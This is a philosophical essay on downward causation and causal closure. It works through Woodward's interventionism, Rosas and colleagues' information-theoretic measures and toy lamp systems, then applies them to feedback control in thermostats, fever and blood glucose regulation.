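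Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance can help us examine this view. Detailed variables L are irrelevant to an effect E, conditional on coarse variables U, if L makes no further difference to E once an intervention has fixed U. Whether L is irrelevant depends on which effect E we choose, and E can belong to any level. Woodward warns against assuming that what holds for one effect also holds for another because the two look alike or belong to the same level, and only evidence about each effect can show whether L is irrelevant to it.

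The condition does not refer to U's own future, which is just one possible choice of E. Closure against lower-level detail is roughly the special case in which E is that future. So a variable could meet the condition for one effect, such as the opening of a channel, and fail it for another, such as its own value a second later. Requiring closure means that a variable must meet the condition for its own future before it can count as a cause of anything else.

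Few real variables meet the condition perfectly, and Woodward allows several ways to relax it. L might be irrelevant for almost all values of U, or U might account for most of the variation in E that L explains. Or L might matter only for an instant, because short-lived differences among the molecules disappear before they affect anything of interest. Each relaxation makes the effect of an intervention on U slightly less definite.

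Woodward concludes only that, when the condition holds, we lose nothing by explaining E with U instead of L. He doesn't claim that an explanation using L, if anyone could produce one, would be worse.

### Pain and wincing

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, introduced conditional irrelevance to clarify how far higher-level explanations can do without lower-level information. *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* uses it against a popular theory of the mind, which holds that being in pain is being in some state or other that plays a certain causal role, such as being caused by tissue damage and making people wince. The state might be the firing of certain nerve fibres in humans and something quite different in an octopus.

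The article argues that such functional properties, including pain, fail both of Woodward's tests. They fail independent fixability because the causes and effects that define pain are not distinct enough from it. If making people wince is part of what makes a state pain, then pain can't cause the wincing.

One reason functionally defined states such as pain fail conditional irrelevance is that their realisers must share the effects that define the state but need not share any others. Pain might raise blood pressure in humans and lower it in octopuses, in which case the realiser would still make a difference to blood pressure once we know that the animal is in pain.

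The other failure arises because the firing of the fibres is distinct from the whole arrangement that gives the firing its role. Suppose an injury cuts the connection from damaged tissue to the fibres but leaves the connection from the fibres to the face. If the fibres fire anyway, the patient winces but, on this theory, is not in pain, because the firing no longer plays its full role. If they don't fire, the patient is not in pain and doesn't wince. The absence of pain therefore has different effects depending on whether the fibres fire.

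This is a serious problem for anyone who defines mental states by their causal roles, but it doesn't extend to every higher-level variable. The article accepts that other higher-order properties, such as temperature, seem to pass. We define a gas's temperature by the motion of its molecules and a membrane's voltage by its charges, not by the effects they are supposed to have.

The article also interprets conditional irrelevance as a condition for a property to make its own causal contribution. A property that failed this condition could still be relevant in Woodward's most permissive sense, which requires only that some change to the property changes the effect, but its realisers would then account for all its effects.

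### Measuring closure

Fernando Rosas and others have defined closure precisely using information theory. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing A reduces our uncertainty about B. If B is the result of a fair coin toss, I(A; B) is 1 bit when we can work out the result from A, and 0 when knowing A doesn't help.

Let X be a detailed process, such as the positions of all the molecules in a gas over time, and let Z be a coarser process that we can calculate from X. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, call Z informationally closed when

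I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

for every length of future, where "past" includes the present. The left side can never be larger than the right, because anyone who knows X can work out Z. When the two sides are equal, someone who already knows the history of Z gains nothing by learning about the molecules, at least for the purpose of predicting Z.

One of their examples is a standard model of diffusion, in which a gas of n molecules occupies two connected chambers. At each step, we choose one molecule at random and, with probability q, move it to the other chamber. Let Z be the number of molecules on the left. If there are 40 molecules and 30 are on the left, the probability that the left chamber loses one at the next step is 3q/4 regardless of which 30 they are, so Z is closed.

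Rosas and colleagues define *causal* closure differently. They group two possible histories of X together if both give the same probabilities for every possible future of Z, and they group the histories of Z in the same way. Z is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one. In that case, every difference among the molecules that matters to Z's future also appears as a difference in Z's history.

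Rosas and colleagues prove that this requirement is equivalent to informational closure, although it looks stronger because informational closure only compares two amounts of information. The groups of X histories are the coarsest summary of X that loses no information about Z's future. If Z's own history predicts that future as well as X's does, the groups of Z histories lose nothing either, so they must make every distinction that the groups of X histories make. They can't make any others, because they are the coarsest summary of Z's history that predicts this well, so the two sets of groups match.

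They use this to define software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value it assigns to c depends on the values of a and b, but not on details such as the electron spins in its transistors. On their account, a system is running software when it has a causally closed higher level, whether or not anyone designed it.

However, this kind of closure excludes only dependence on lower-level detail. A program can be closed even if its future changes when a user types in a new value for a, as long as X doesn't include the user. If X includes the user's brain and fingers, the detailed state may predict the next keystroke when the program's variables don't, in which case the program isn't closed.

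A series of fair coin tosses also counts as closed if nothing in X predicts the tosses. Its history gives 0 bits of information about its future, so both sides of the equation are zero. Rosas and colleagues recognise this problem and classify such processes as computationally trivial. A level can therefore be closed in their sense without determining any of its own future.

### Four lamps

A small invented system can separate closure from downward causation. Imagine four lamps, a, b, c and d, each either on (1) or off (0). Once a second they all change together, according to these rules:

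- Lamp a takes the value that d had.
- Lamp b stays as it was.
- Lamp c comes on if a and b were different, and goes off if they were the same.
- Lamp d comes on or goes off according to a fair coin toss.

Let Z be 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are the same. Logicians write this as Z = a XOR b. Z is a higher-level variable in a minimal sense, since it depends on the joint state of two lamps and neither lamp settles it alone. With a prime for the next second, the rules give c′ = Z and Z′ = a′ XOR b′ = d XOR b. When d is off, there are four possibilities:

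| a | b | Z | c one second later | Z one second later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When d is on, the last column is reversed and the others stay the same.

Suppose that all 16 states of the lamps are equally likely at the start. Z always matches the next value of c, so it gives 1 bit about that value. But whatever Z is now, its next value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so Z gives 0 bits about its own future. A longer record of Z wouldn't help. Lamp b never changes, but a gets the result of a new coin toss every second, so the record of Z is a string of random tosses. Someone who can see all four lamps can predict Z's next value exactly, because b and d together determine it. The two sides of the closure equation are therefore 0 bits and 1 bit, so Z is not closed.

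Z nevertheless passes Woodward's test for causing c. Suppose a and b are both off. Someone can change Z from 0 to 1 by switching on either a or b, and c comes on a second later in both cases. But the next value of Z changes if they switch on b and not if they switch on a. So Z has a regular effect on lamp c but not on its own future.

Some people will not want to call Z a higher-level variable, because a system of four lamps is so simple. Woodward doubts that his conditions are sufficient for downward causation. He suggests also requiring the higher-level variable to have some coherence, as when a heat bath affects all the molecules of a gas in a coordinated way, though he doesn't know how to state this precisely. If there were a billion lamps, whether an odd or even number were on would probably fail this condition, since switching any one lamp would change odd to even or even to odd. The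 lamp example shows only that a variable can act regularly on a lower-level one without being closed. Evidence that this happens in nature has to come from cases such as the nerve cell.

### A pattern that outlives its parts

The opposite combination is also possible. Take two lamps, x and y, and let Z be 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Every second, a fair coin toss sets x. Then y is set to match x if Z was 0, and to differ from x if Z was 1. In symbols, x′ is random and y′ = x′ XOR Z. It follows that

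Z′ = x′ XOR y′ = x′ XOR (x′ XOR Z) = Z.

Z never changes, so its current value gives 1 bit about its next value. Seeing both lamps doesn't improve the prediction, so Z is closed. But knowing Z doesn't help predict either lamp alone, because x and y are each equally likely to be on or off in a second's time, whatever the value of Z. Z affects only their combination. If Z is 1, the lamps can't both be on or both be off.

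*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) calls the two sides of this distinction downward causation and causal decoupling. In downward causation, a property of the whole system gives information about the future of a particular part that none of the parts gives by itself. In causal decoupling, the property gives information about its own future that no single part gives. Z in the two-lamp system is purely decoupled, the kind of property the paper describes as "a sort of statistical ghost", because it perpetuates itself without affecting either lamp separately.

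It is debatable whether the ghost affects the lamps. Z gives 1 bit of information about the pair, which is a lower-level state. But this is the same bit that Z gives about its own next value, because Z persisting just means that two combinations of the lamps are ruled out.

In one sense, Z also affects y alone, because y depends entirely on Z if someone fixes the new value of x by hand. Woodward distinguishes a total cause, which makes a difference overall, from a contributing cause, which makes a difference when other variables are held fixed. *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* illustrates this with birth control pills. If the pills promoted clots in one way but also prevented pregnancy, which itself promotes clots, they might leave the overall risk of a clot unchanged and would still contribute to clots. Under my rules, Z likewise contributes to y although it has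 no overall effect on y.

A higher-level variable can be closed and also affect each part of the system. *Software in the natural world* gives another example, the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each neuron is on or off and the connections between neurons store patterns. Its higher-level variable is the overlap between the network's present state and each stored pattern, and this variable is closed. Suppose there is one stored pattern and three quarters of the neurons match it. With a moderate amount of noise (β = 2), each neuron then has about an 88% chance of matching the pattern at the next step, regardless of which neurons match it now, so the overlap has a regular effect on every neuron.

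### How much do the parts reveal by themselves?

It is hard to calculate exactly how much information a whole provides beyond its parts, so the 2020 paper offers three simpler measures. For a higher-level variable Z and parts x₁, x₂ and so on, they are:

- Δ = the largest value, over all parts j, of I(Z; xⱼ′) − Σᵢ I(xᵢ; xⱼ′)
- Ψ = I(Z; Z′) − Σⱼ I(xⱼ; Z′)
- Γ = the largest value, over all parts j, of I(Z; xⱼ′)

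If Δ is positive, there is downward causation. In the four-lamp system, Δ is 1, because Z gives 1 bit of information about the future of c and no single lamp gives any. If Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, there is causal decoupling, as in the two-lamp system, where Ψ is 1 and Γ is 0.

A negative or zero Ψ is inconclusive. Rosas and colleagues simulated flocks of ten birds and took the centre of the flock as the higher-level variable. When the birds had no tendency to avoid one another, they circled a slowly moving centre. Ψ was negative in this case because each bird's position gave much the same information about where the centre would be, and Ψ subtracts that shared information once for each bird.

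These measures also set a different standard from Woodward's. Suppose lamp c comes on only when a and b are both on, and let U be 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. U determines c completely, whichever of the three realisers of U = 0 occurs, so Woodward would count it as a cause. If all states of a and b are equally likely, U gives about 0.81 bits of information about c. But a alone gives 0.31 bits and so does b, which leaves only 0.19 bits that come from the two lamps jointly. Rosas and colleagues look for influence that is absent from the parts taken singly, whereas Woodward requires only that the influence be regular. A higher-level variable can therefore be a good cause by Woodward's standard even if its individual parts carry much of the information about the effect.

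Their own example of downward causation shows how little it depends on closure. In a row of bits, the first becomes 1 or 0 depending on whether the previous row had an odd or even number of 1s (its parity), and coin tosses set the rest. The parity of one row therefore affects the first bit of the next. Because of the coin tosses, however, even the complete state of a row gives no information about the next row's parity. Parity is trivially closed by the 2024 definition, since a row's parity and its complete state both give zero information about the next row's parity. The four-lamp system is a better test for someone who requires closure, because the details of that system do determine Z's future, while Z's own history gives no information about it.

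### Prediction and intervention

Information measures apply to any table of probabilities, including one obtained by observing a system without intervening in it. This makes them easy to use but limits what they can establish about causes.

Suppose a hidden timer switches lamp a on or off at random and puts lamp c in the same state a second later, while b stays off. Z would predict c perfectly, but switching a by hand would not affect c. Observation can also miss a real effect. If a and b happened to match in every recording, Z would never vary, and an observer could not learn from the data that lighting a alone would light c.

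Rosas and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that when their data come from observation, "causation" should have the weaker meaning associated with the economist Clive Granger, roughly that one thing helps to predict another. In 2024 they gave a similar warning that causal closure supports conclusions about interventions only if X is fully observed or if the probabilities would stay the same under intervention.

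Two applications in *Reconciling emergences* illustrate the difference. One used the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and some clusters of cells travel across it like particles. The researchers set up pairs of particles at random on a board of 225 cells, let them collide and ran the game for 1,000 steps. The types of particle at the start gave much information about the types at the end (Ψ was about 0.58) but almost none about any single cell (Γ was about 0.009). Since the researchers set the starting positions and knew the rules, no hidden cause could explain this result.

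The other application used recordings from 64 electrodes on the brain of a macaque as it reached for things. The higher-level variable was a program's estimate of the monkey's wrist position, based on these recordings. Over 8 milliseconds, Ψ was about 1.28 and Γ about 0.05. This suggests that information about movement persists in the overall pattern of activity without showing up much in any one electrode's signal. But nobody altered the pattern to test its effects, and sensations from the moving arm or activity in brain areas without electrodes might have sustained it.

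Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, revise the measure of downward causation to use interventions. Instead of taking the states of the parts as they come, they set every part independently and at random, with all its values equally likely. The information that the parts then give about a later state is called effective information, or EI. The strength of downward causation on part j is

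DCⱼ = EI(all parts → xⱼ′) − Σᵢ EI(xᵢ → xⱼ′).

For the four lamps, the new measure gives 1 bit for lamp c and 0 for each of the others. Lamps a and b have predictable futures, but a single lamp is enough to predict each one. In the two-lamp system, the result is 0 for both lamps, so by both the new measure and the old one, only the four-lamp system contains downward causation.

The random settings would expose the hidden timer, because *a* would no longer predict *c* once its values were set at random. They also remove the problem with the flock, because parts set independently don't carry the same information. Yang and colleagues also complain that the 2020 paper didn't specify which part the whole was acting on. This is true of its overall index for a system, but less fair to its definition for a particular property, which does refer to the parts affected.

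The new measure can also split downward causation into two parts. If the next value of x₁ is (x₁ AND x₂) XOR x₃, the downward causation on x₁ is 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.5 bits depend on how x₁ responds to its surroundings, and the other 0.31 bits come from x₂ and x₃ acting jointly.

Even so, DC measures only how much the parts do together and doesn't identify a higher-level variable as the cause. It also depends heavily on treating all the settings as equally likely. If 20 switches must all be on before a lamp lights, random settings will light it about once in a million tries, and the effective information is only about 0.00002 bits. Yet switching them all on lights the lamp every time. The 2020 paper had made a related criticism of earlier work, that giving equal weight to all possible states can count transitions the real system never makes. Yang and colleagues agree that physical laws and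 shared causes may prevent anyone from setting the parts of a real system independently.

Yang and colleagues also applied their method to air pollution in the Chinese city of Hangzhou. They trained a neural network to forecast ozone 12 hours ahead at each monitoring station, then varied its inputs at random. Changing the pollution inputs for a few stations strongly affected the forecasts for others. But they intervened on the network, not on the air, and the inputs left out emissions from traffic and industry. If the same emissions affect two stations at different times, the network may learn to use one station to predict the other. The researchers therefore describe their results as facts about the trained network, which seems right.

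### Is an unclosed variable only a summary?

Someone who requires closure could accept all this about the lamps and still deny that Z is a cause. Lamp c is wired to a and b, so on this view only those two lamps act on c, and "a and b are different" is just a convenient summary of their states.

There would also be no science of Z, because no rule predicts Z's future from Z alone. In the gas with two chambers, by contrast, a single rule relates the number of molecules on the left now to the probability of each number later. McKenzie thinks scientific disciplines can be partly independent of one another because people can understand what happens within a level without referring to other levels. That independence is lost if a level's future depends on details below it.

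Kim had a related worry about properties with many realisers. He thought causal powers individuate genuine scientific kinds. If pain has different effects in different creatures, depending on what realises it, then "pain" groups together several kinds of state and isn't a kind of its own. One could say the same about Z = 1, which leads to one future for Z when a is on and b is off, and to another when b is on and a is off.

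However, closure doesn't answer the objection that a variable only summarises lower-level facts. The number of molecules in the left chamber is closed, but it is still a summary of where the molecules are. If being a summary prevents Z from causing anything, it also prevents the number of molecules from doing so. This is Kim's exclusion argument again, and it applies to closed and unclosed levels alike.

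Kim's requirement is also too strong if it means that realisers must agree in all their effects. Two arrangements of the gas with 30 molecules on the left have the same implications for how many will be on the left later, but not for where a particular molecule will be. Almost any variable with many realisers would fail this requirement, including closed ones. If realisers need to agree only in some effects, we have to say which. Someone who requires closure has chosen one effect, the variable's own future, and needs a reason to think that agreement in this effect determines whether the variable can cause anything else.

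General laws don't require the higher level to be closed. "Whenever a and b differ, c comes on a second later" has no exceptions, applies to both realisers of Z = 1 and correctly predicts what will happen if someone intervenes. This law connects two levels rather than staying within one. Physiologists found laws of this sort for nerve cells by holding the voltage constant and measuring the channels, so they didn't need a law for how the voltage itself changes.

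Closure is still a sensible requirement for a level that is to have a science of its own, though not for every variable that has effects. If a variable regularly affects only one other thing, we have little reason to speak of a level. Woodward thinks that we group variables into levels partly because the same details are irrelevant to many of them at once, as the positions of single molecules are to the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas. A group of variables that also determines its own future is an even better candidate for a level.

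Lack of closure also limits how far ahead a cause can have effects. If Z is 1 now, lamp c will be on in one second. A second after that, its state will depend on what b and d are now, and Z gives no information about it. To keep c on, someone has to check a and b every second and switch one whenever they match, much as the voltage clamp keeps correcting the voltage of an axon.

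## What do thermostats and homeostasis show?

The voltage clamp and the landlord's thermostat are both feedback controllers, devices that keep checking a variable and correcting it. Defenders of downward causation often cite such devices because a single setting seems to govern what many components do.

### The parts of a feedback loop

In *Glycemia Regulation*, Bich, Mossio and Soto (2020) borrow a list of five parts from an account that physiologists use in teaching. In the landlord's room, a dial fixes the set point at 20 degrees. A sensor measures the air temperature, which is 18 degrees. A comparator subtracts the measured temperature from the set point and gives an error of 2 degrees. A controller turns the error into a signal to the heater, which is the actuator (physiologists say "effector"). As the air warms, the error shrinks and the heating stops.

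Anything else that changes the temperature, such as a cold front or an open window, is a disturbance. The thermostat responds to both in the same way because its response depends only on the error. The feedback is negative because the response opposes the error. If someone wired the heater to come on when the room was too hot, the error would grow.

The idea comes from both physiology and engineering. The French physiologist Claude Bernard argued in the nineteenth century that an animal's cells live in an internal environment of blood and other fluids, which the body keeps steady. In the 1920s the American physiologist Walter Cannon named this steadiness homeostasis. Engineers had long used governors to control the speed of steam engines, and James Clerk Maxwell published a mathematical analysis of them in 1868. In the 1940s the mathematician Norbert Wiener and others brought the two traditions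 together in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Since then, physiologists have commonly described the body in the same terms as thermostats.

### A heater that misses its target

A simple model shows how much a set point controls. Let x be the temperature of a warm body and E the temperature of its surroundings:

dx/dt = a(E − x) + u

The left side is the rate at which x changes, in degrees per hour. The constant a measures how easily heat passes between the body and its surroundings, and u is the heating. Without any heating, x drifts towards E. A basic controller makes the heating proportional to the error:

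u = k(r − x)

Here r is the set point, and k, the gain, measures how strongly the controller responds to an error. Suppose that a = 1, k = 9 and r = 37. (These numbers make the arithmetic easy and don't come from measurements of a person.) The temperature settles when the heating exactly replaces the heat that the body loses, which happens at

x = (aE + kr)/(a + k).

With surroundings at 7 degrees, x settles at 34, which is 3 degrees short of the set point. It can't settle at 37, because the error would then be zero, the heating would stop and the body would cool. A lasting error of 3 degrees produces the 27 degrees per hour of heating that the body needs.

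With surroundings at 17, x settles at 35. A 10-degree change in the surroundings therefore changes x by only 1 degree, compared with 10 degrees without the controller. If the surroundings stay at 7 and someone raises r to 39, x settles at 35.8. The set point has a regular effect on the temperature, even though the temperature never reaches it.

Now suppose that the heater can supply at most 20 degrees per hour. When the surroundings are at 7, the heater runs at full power and x settles at 27. Raising the set point from 37 to 39 changes nothing, because any set point above about 29 gives the same result. When the surroundings are at 17, the same increase raises x from 35 to 36.8, which takes 19.8 of the 20 degrees per hour available. Whether changing the set point affects x therefore depends on the heater's maximum output and the temperature of the surroundings.

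### Removing the error

Engineers can remove the lasting error by making the controller respond to past errors as well as the present one. This is integral control. Let z be the running total of the error, so that dz/dt = r − x, and let

u = k(r − x) + cz,

where c is a positive constant. As long as x is below r, z keeps growing and adds more heating. It stops growing only when x equals r, so x now settles at exactly 37. With surroundings at 7, the accumulated error supplies all 30 degrees per hour that this requires. If the surroundings warm to 17, z falls until it supplies 20, and x returns to 37.

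This works only while the heater has capacity to spare. If its limit is 20, it can't hold the body at 37 when the surroundings are colder than 17. At 7 degrees, x settles at 27 as before, while z grows by 10 every hour to no effect, which engineers call windup. If the surroundings then warm to 20, the accumulated z keeps the heater at full power, and x can climb to almost 40 before z falls enough to reduce the heating.

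A chemical can provide integral control without anything doing arithmetic, as long as its concentration rises at a rate proportional to the error. In *Local imperfect feedback control in non-equilibrium biophysical systems enabled by thermodynamic constraints*, Floyd, Dinner and Vaikuntanathan (2026) show that in a broad class of models of biochemical networks, simple feedback on a few reaction rates amounts to integral control and can return the system to a set point after a disturbance. They prove that with one regulator, a set point that is stable against small disturbances is also stable against large ones, however the network is arranged. The proofs make it easier to see how crude chemistry could hold a variable steady, but they only cover reactions in which molecules change one at a time, and they don't establish that a particular organ works this way.

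### Who sets the set point?

In *Top-down causation and emergence*, Ellis treats feedback control as a distinct class of downward causation. Ellis argues that goals determine the outcome and that "the whole purpose of such systems is to make initial conditions irrelevant". The model supports the claim about initial conditions. With surroundings at 7, bodies that start at 20 and 36 both end up at 34. But Ellis also says that boundary conditions don't determine the outcome, which is too strong. The temperature of the surroundings is a boundary condition, and it always affects where the proportional controller settles. It also affects where the integral controller settles once the heater reaches its limit.

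In a later and more careful paper, *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, Ellis (2020) says that in feedback control a goal operates at one level but another level sets it, so neither level is complete by itself. In the model, the future of x depends on r, which the equations don't determine. In the tenant's room, the landlord chooses r. The gain and maximum heating depend on the wiring and fuel supply, which the dial doesn't control.

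A thermostat's set point constrains the heater, and through it the air molecules, even though the set point belongs to a level that doesn't determine its own future. This doesn't count against the set point as a cause, because the set point, like the temperature at the sensor, depends on inputs and not on how it is realised.

### Shivering to stay hot

An experiment by Lenhardt, Negishi and colleagues (1999), reported in *The effects of physical treatment on induced fever in humans*, suggests that the body still controls its temperature during a fever. They gave nine volunteers interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, on three separate days to cause a fever. On one day the volunteers had a cotton blanket, on another the researchers blew 15°C air over them, and on another the volunteers adjusted a flow of warm air until they were comfortable.

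The volunteers' average peak temperatures were 38.4°C with the blanket, 38.1°C with the cold air and 38.5°C with the warm air, and the differences were not statistically significant. But in the cold air they often shivered, used 35 to 40% more oxygen and were miserable. Their bodies worked harder to stay feverish, much as the heater in the model works harder when the surroundings get colder. With only nine volunteers, the experiment can't rule out a small effect of cooling on core temperature, but it is good evidence that the body was defending a higher temperature than usual.

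During an infection, cells lining the brain's blood vessels make prostaglandin E2, the small molecule that raises the defended temperature by acting on neurons in the preoptic hypothalamus, a region near the base of the brain. Kugelberg, Erkstam and colleagues (2026), in *EP3 is the only prostaglandin E receptor required for lipopolysaccharide-induced fever*, compared mice that lacked one or another of its four receptors. They injected the mice with a component of bacterial cell walls through tubes already in place, because handling a mouse can itself raise its temperature.

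Mice without the EP1 or EP2 receptor, or without EP4 in the nervous system, developed normal fevers. Mice without EP3 had no fever and immediately became colder than normal. So without EP3, the regulated temperature can't rise in the usual way, and the same infection signal lowers body temperature instead.

To raise its temperature, the body must also stop resisting the rise. Blomqvist (2024) notes in *Prostaglandin E2 production in the brainstem parabrachial nucleus facilitates the febrile response* that body temperature normally stays within a range of 1°C, and that exercise or a hot room quickly causes sweating. During a fever, which can reach 41°C, something must suppress this response. Recent experiments suggest that prostaglandin E2 does so partly by acting on brainstem neurons that relay temperature signals to the hypothalamus.

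Doctors can also change the body's counterparts of r and k. According to *Desflurane reduces the gain of thermoregulatory arteriovenous shunt vasoconstriction*, blood vessels in volunteers' fingers narrowed at a core temperature of 35.6°C under the anaesthetic gas desflurane, instead of 36.8°C without it. The gas also cut the gain to a third, so that for each further degree of cooling, blood flow through the finger fell by 0.8 millilitres per minute instead of 2.4.

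In *Desflurane reduces the febrile response to administration of interleukin-2*, volunteers given interleukin-2, a fever-causing protein, reached an average peak temperature of 38.6°C without the anaesthetic desflurane, 37.7°C with a moderate dose of it and 37.2°C with a larger one. The immune signal therefore has its usual effect only if the nerves and blood vessels can respond to it. Desflurane changes both the threshold and the gain, so these figures don't show how much each change reduced the fever.

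### Does the body have a set point?

Many specialists in body temperature doubt that the body has a target temperature, or set point, although fever is usually explained as a rise in one. The teaching model in *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction*, for example, describes fever as a change of target from 37 to 39°C, after which a person at 37°C shivers and looks for a blanket.

Romanovsky (2007), in *Thermoregulation*, argues that shivering, sweating and the narrowing of blood vessels each have their own loop, with its own sensors, nerve pathways and threshold, and that no single controller works out an overall body temperature and compares it with a reference value. The loops appear coordinated because they all affect and respond to body temperature. When someone gets cold, the vessels in the skin narrow first, which takes little energy. If that isn't enough, body temperature keeps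 falling until it reaches the threshold for shivering. Romanovsky proposes the term "balance point" for the resulting temperature.

Imeri (2017), in *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, describes giving up the idea of a set point after years of teaching it to medical students. Imeri now pictures thermoregulation as a cane stuck loosely in the ground, with ropes pulling it in different directions. The thresholds of the loops shift in a fever but not in a marathon runner, whose body produces heat faster than it can lose it.

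The best evidence for separate loops is that their thresholds can move independently. When a bacterial toxin puts rats into shock, the threshold for producing extra heat falls by about 2°C, but the threshold for widening the blood vessels in the tail falls by a few tenths of a degree or not at all. Critics object that the rats need to keep those vessels narrow to maintain blood pressure. Romanovsky answers that this may explain why the thresholds separate, but doesn't show that they move together. Behaviour also seems to have its own pathways. Rats with damage to the preoptic hypothalamus still seek out warm or cold places, although their automatic responses depend on that region.

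Results from people with mild fevers look more like a change to a single set point. In *The effect of pyrogen administration on sweating and vasoconstriction thresholds* (1999), researchers warmed eight men until they sweated and then cooled them until their blood vessels narrowed. The gap between the two thresholds was about 0.4°C with or without a fever, but both thresholds were higher during a fever. Without a fever, the gap widened to 1.9°C under the anesthetic desflurane, so these thresholds can move independently in people too. A fever signal that acts on several separate loops would explain both findings.

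*The thermoregulation system and how it works* (2018) presents the "dynamic federation" of independent loops as the consensus. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* keeps the older term, "set point", but applies it to the threshold of each effector and calls the overall result the "balance point".

Measurements of body temperature alone may not be able to settle the question. Suppose that the model has two control loops instead of one. One has a gain of 6 and a target of 38, and the other has a gain of 3 and a target of 35. Their combined heating is

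u = 6(38 − x) + 3(35 − x) = 9(37 − x),

which is exactly the heating from the original controller. The body behaves as if it had a set point of 37, although neither loop has that target. (In a real body, each loop is active only beyond its threshold, so adding them like this works only while both are active.)

This combined set point is a higher-level variable because it depends on both loops jointly. It has a regular effect on body temperature, x, but not on what the first loop does. Someone can raise the combined set point from 37 to 39 by changing the first loop's target from 38 to 41 or the second loop's from 35 to 41. In surroundings at 7 degrees, x settles at 35.8 in both cases, but the first loop's heating is 31.2 degrees per hour in the first case and 13.2 in the second.

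The dispute therefore matters for downward causation. If the body has a single controller, a higher set point literally makes the muscles shiver. If it has a federation of loops, body temperature and the threshold for shivering together cause the shivering, and the balance point is mostly a result of what the loops do. On either account, body temperature itself affects the components.

Engineers have built a device with a set point of this distributed kind. *Artificial homeostatic temperature regulation via bio-inspired feedback mechanisms* describes an electronic circuit that controls the temperature of a plate without anyone entering a target. The plate settles at a temperature that depends on the connections between artificial neurons, and the experimenters changed this temperature by strengthening or weakening those connections.

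### Five grams of sugar

An adult's blood contains only about 5 grams of glucose, roughly what the brain uses in an hour. A meal can add many times that amount. When the concentration rises, beta cells in the pancreas release more of the hormone insulin, which makes muscle and fat take up glucose and makes the liver store it as glycogen. When the concentration falls, alpha cells in the pancreas release more of the hormone glucagon, which makes the liver turn glycogen back into glucose. As a result, a healthy person's blood glucose level before breakfast is usually about 5 millimoles per litre.

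Bich and colleagues think that describing this as a textbook feedback loop leaves out too much. The description leads people to look for one organ to match each part of a thermostat, but the pancreas is both sensor and controller, and nobody has clearly located a comparator. It also draws attention away from other influences, such as the gut and the nervous system, treats every arrow in the diagram as the same kind of causal relation, and takes the set point for granted.

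One proposal is to classify the parts of the system that regulates glucose by what they act on. Enzymes and the transporters in cell membranes act on glucose directly. Insulin acts on those enzymes and transporters, for example by bringing more transporters to the surface of muscle cells. The gut and the nervous system in turn influence the release of insulin. Insulin is therefore a higher-order control than a transporter, although it is a smaller molecule and the transporter isn't part of it.

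Glucose detection in beta cells also includes a step like the one in the squid axon. The cells break glucose down, which raises their ATP relative to their ADP. This closes certain potassium channels, and the resulting change in voltage across the membrane opens calcium channels. The calcium that enters makes stored packets of insulin fuse with the membrane and empty into the blood.

People with untreated type 1 diabetes often have too much glucagon, so the liver adds glucose to blood that already has an excess. A simple loop can mislead here, because if high glucose only reduced the release of glucagon, these people should have very little of it. One reason they have too much is that insulin normally restrains the alpha cells next to the beta cells, and in type 1 diabetes most of the beta cells are gone. Another is that long periods of high glucose seem to stimulate alpha cells directly,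 an effect researchers have produced in healthy animals by infusing glucose.

This counts against a loop with only three variables, but less clearly against feedback models in general. A modeller could add an arrow from insulin to the alpha cells, and Bich and colleagues acknowledge that feedback diagrams can be extended to include new findings. They still say that their approach explains everything a feedback model explains, and more. That seems premature, because they offer their own diagram as a "proof of concept", and it doesn't yet predict how far glucose will rise after a given meal, which even a crude set of equations can do.

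Their complaint about the set point is stronger. A feedback loop explains how blood glucose returns to a level, but not why that level is 5 millimoles per litre. A designer or landlord chooses a thermostat's set point, but nobody chose this one, and there may be no part of the body that stores it. Glucose is also less steady than textbooks suggest. Continuous monitoring has found that some people with normal results on standard tests spend a significant part of the day in the prediabetic or diabetic range. On their view, organisms keep glucose steady only as far as this helps them stay alive, so they can let it vary when circumstances change, much as they let their temperature rise in a fever.

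A controller in the body also depends on what it controls. *Regulation in ecological systems* summarises earlier work by Bich and others, in which a biological regulator must be produced by the system it regulates but partly decoupled from it, meaning that it works on a different time scale and has different chemical requirements. The beta cells of the pancreas, which regulate blood glucose, meet this description. They need glucose to live, but they store insulin, so they can respond to a meal before making more.

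### Isn't a thermostat just another component?

A sceptic can object that none of this is downward causation. The thermostat and the heater are separate devices connected by a wire. Neither is part of the other, so the causation between them is sideways. The same is true of the hypothalamus and the muscles, or the pancreas and the liver.

If levels are levels of part and whole, the sceptic is right about these examples. Ellis would call the thermostat "higher" because it sets the context in which the heater works, but that follows from how Ellis defines the word. Turning the dial changes what the heater does, and the heater doesn't move the dial. This asymmetry is a good reason to speak of levels of *control*. But control by itself doesn't make the cause a higher-level variable, since one molecule can control another, as when a single insulin molecule binds to a receptor on a muscle cell.

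Perhaps a controller belongs to a higher level when it represents a goal. Winning and Bechtel point out that people set thermostats but can't set a Watt governor in the same way. The governor's weights swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. This keeps the engine near a certain speed, but no separate part represents that speed. A thermostat's dial does represent a temperature, so someone can change the goal without rebuilding the machine. Many things can realise the goal of 20 degrees, including the position of a metal strip, a voltage or a number in a computer's memory.

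What the dial represents depends on the rest of the system. If the sensor reads 2 degrees too low, a dial marked 20 will keep the room at 22. The heater responds to the dial's position, not to the number printed on it. We can reasonably treat the goal as a higher-level variable if different ways of storing it all have the same effect on the heater, but representing a goal isn't enough by itself to justify this.

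The clearest reason to call a variable higher-level is that it depends on the joint state of many components. Feedback loops contain such variables. One is the air temperature at the sensor, which moves the thermostat's switch. Similarly, the temperature of the brain affects how often a single heat-sensitive neuron fires, and the concentration of glucose in the blood affects individual channels in a beta cell. The step the sceptic examined, from the thermostat to the heater, is sideways, but the loop also includes downward steps.

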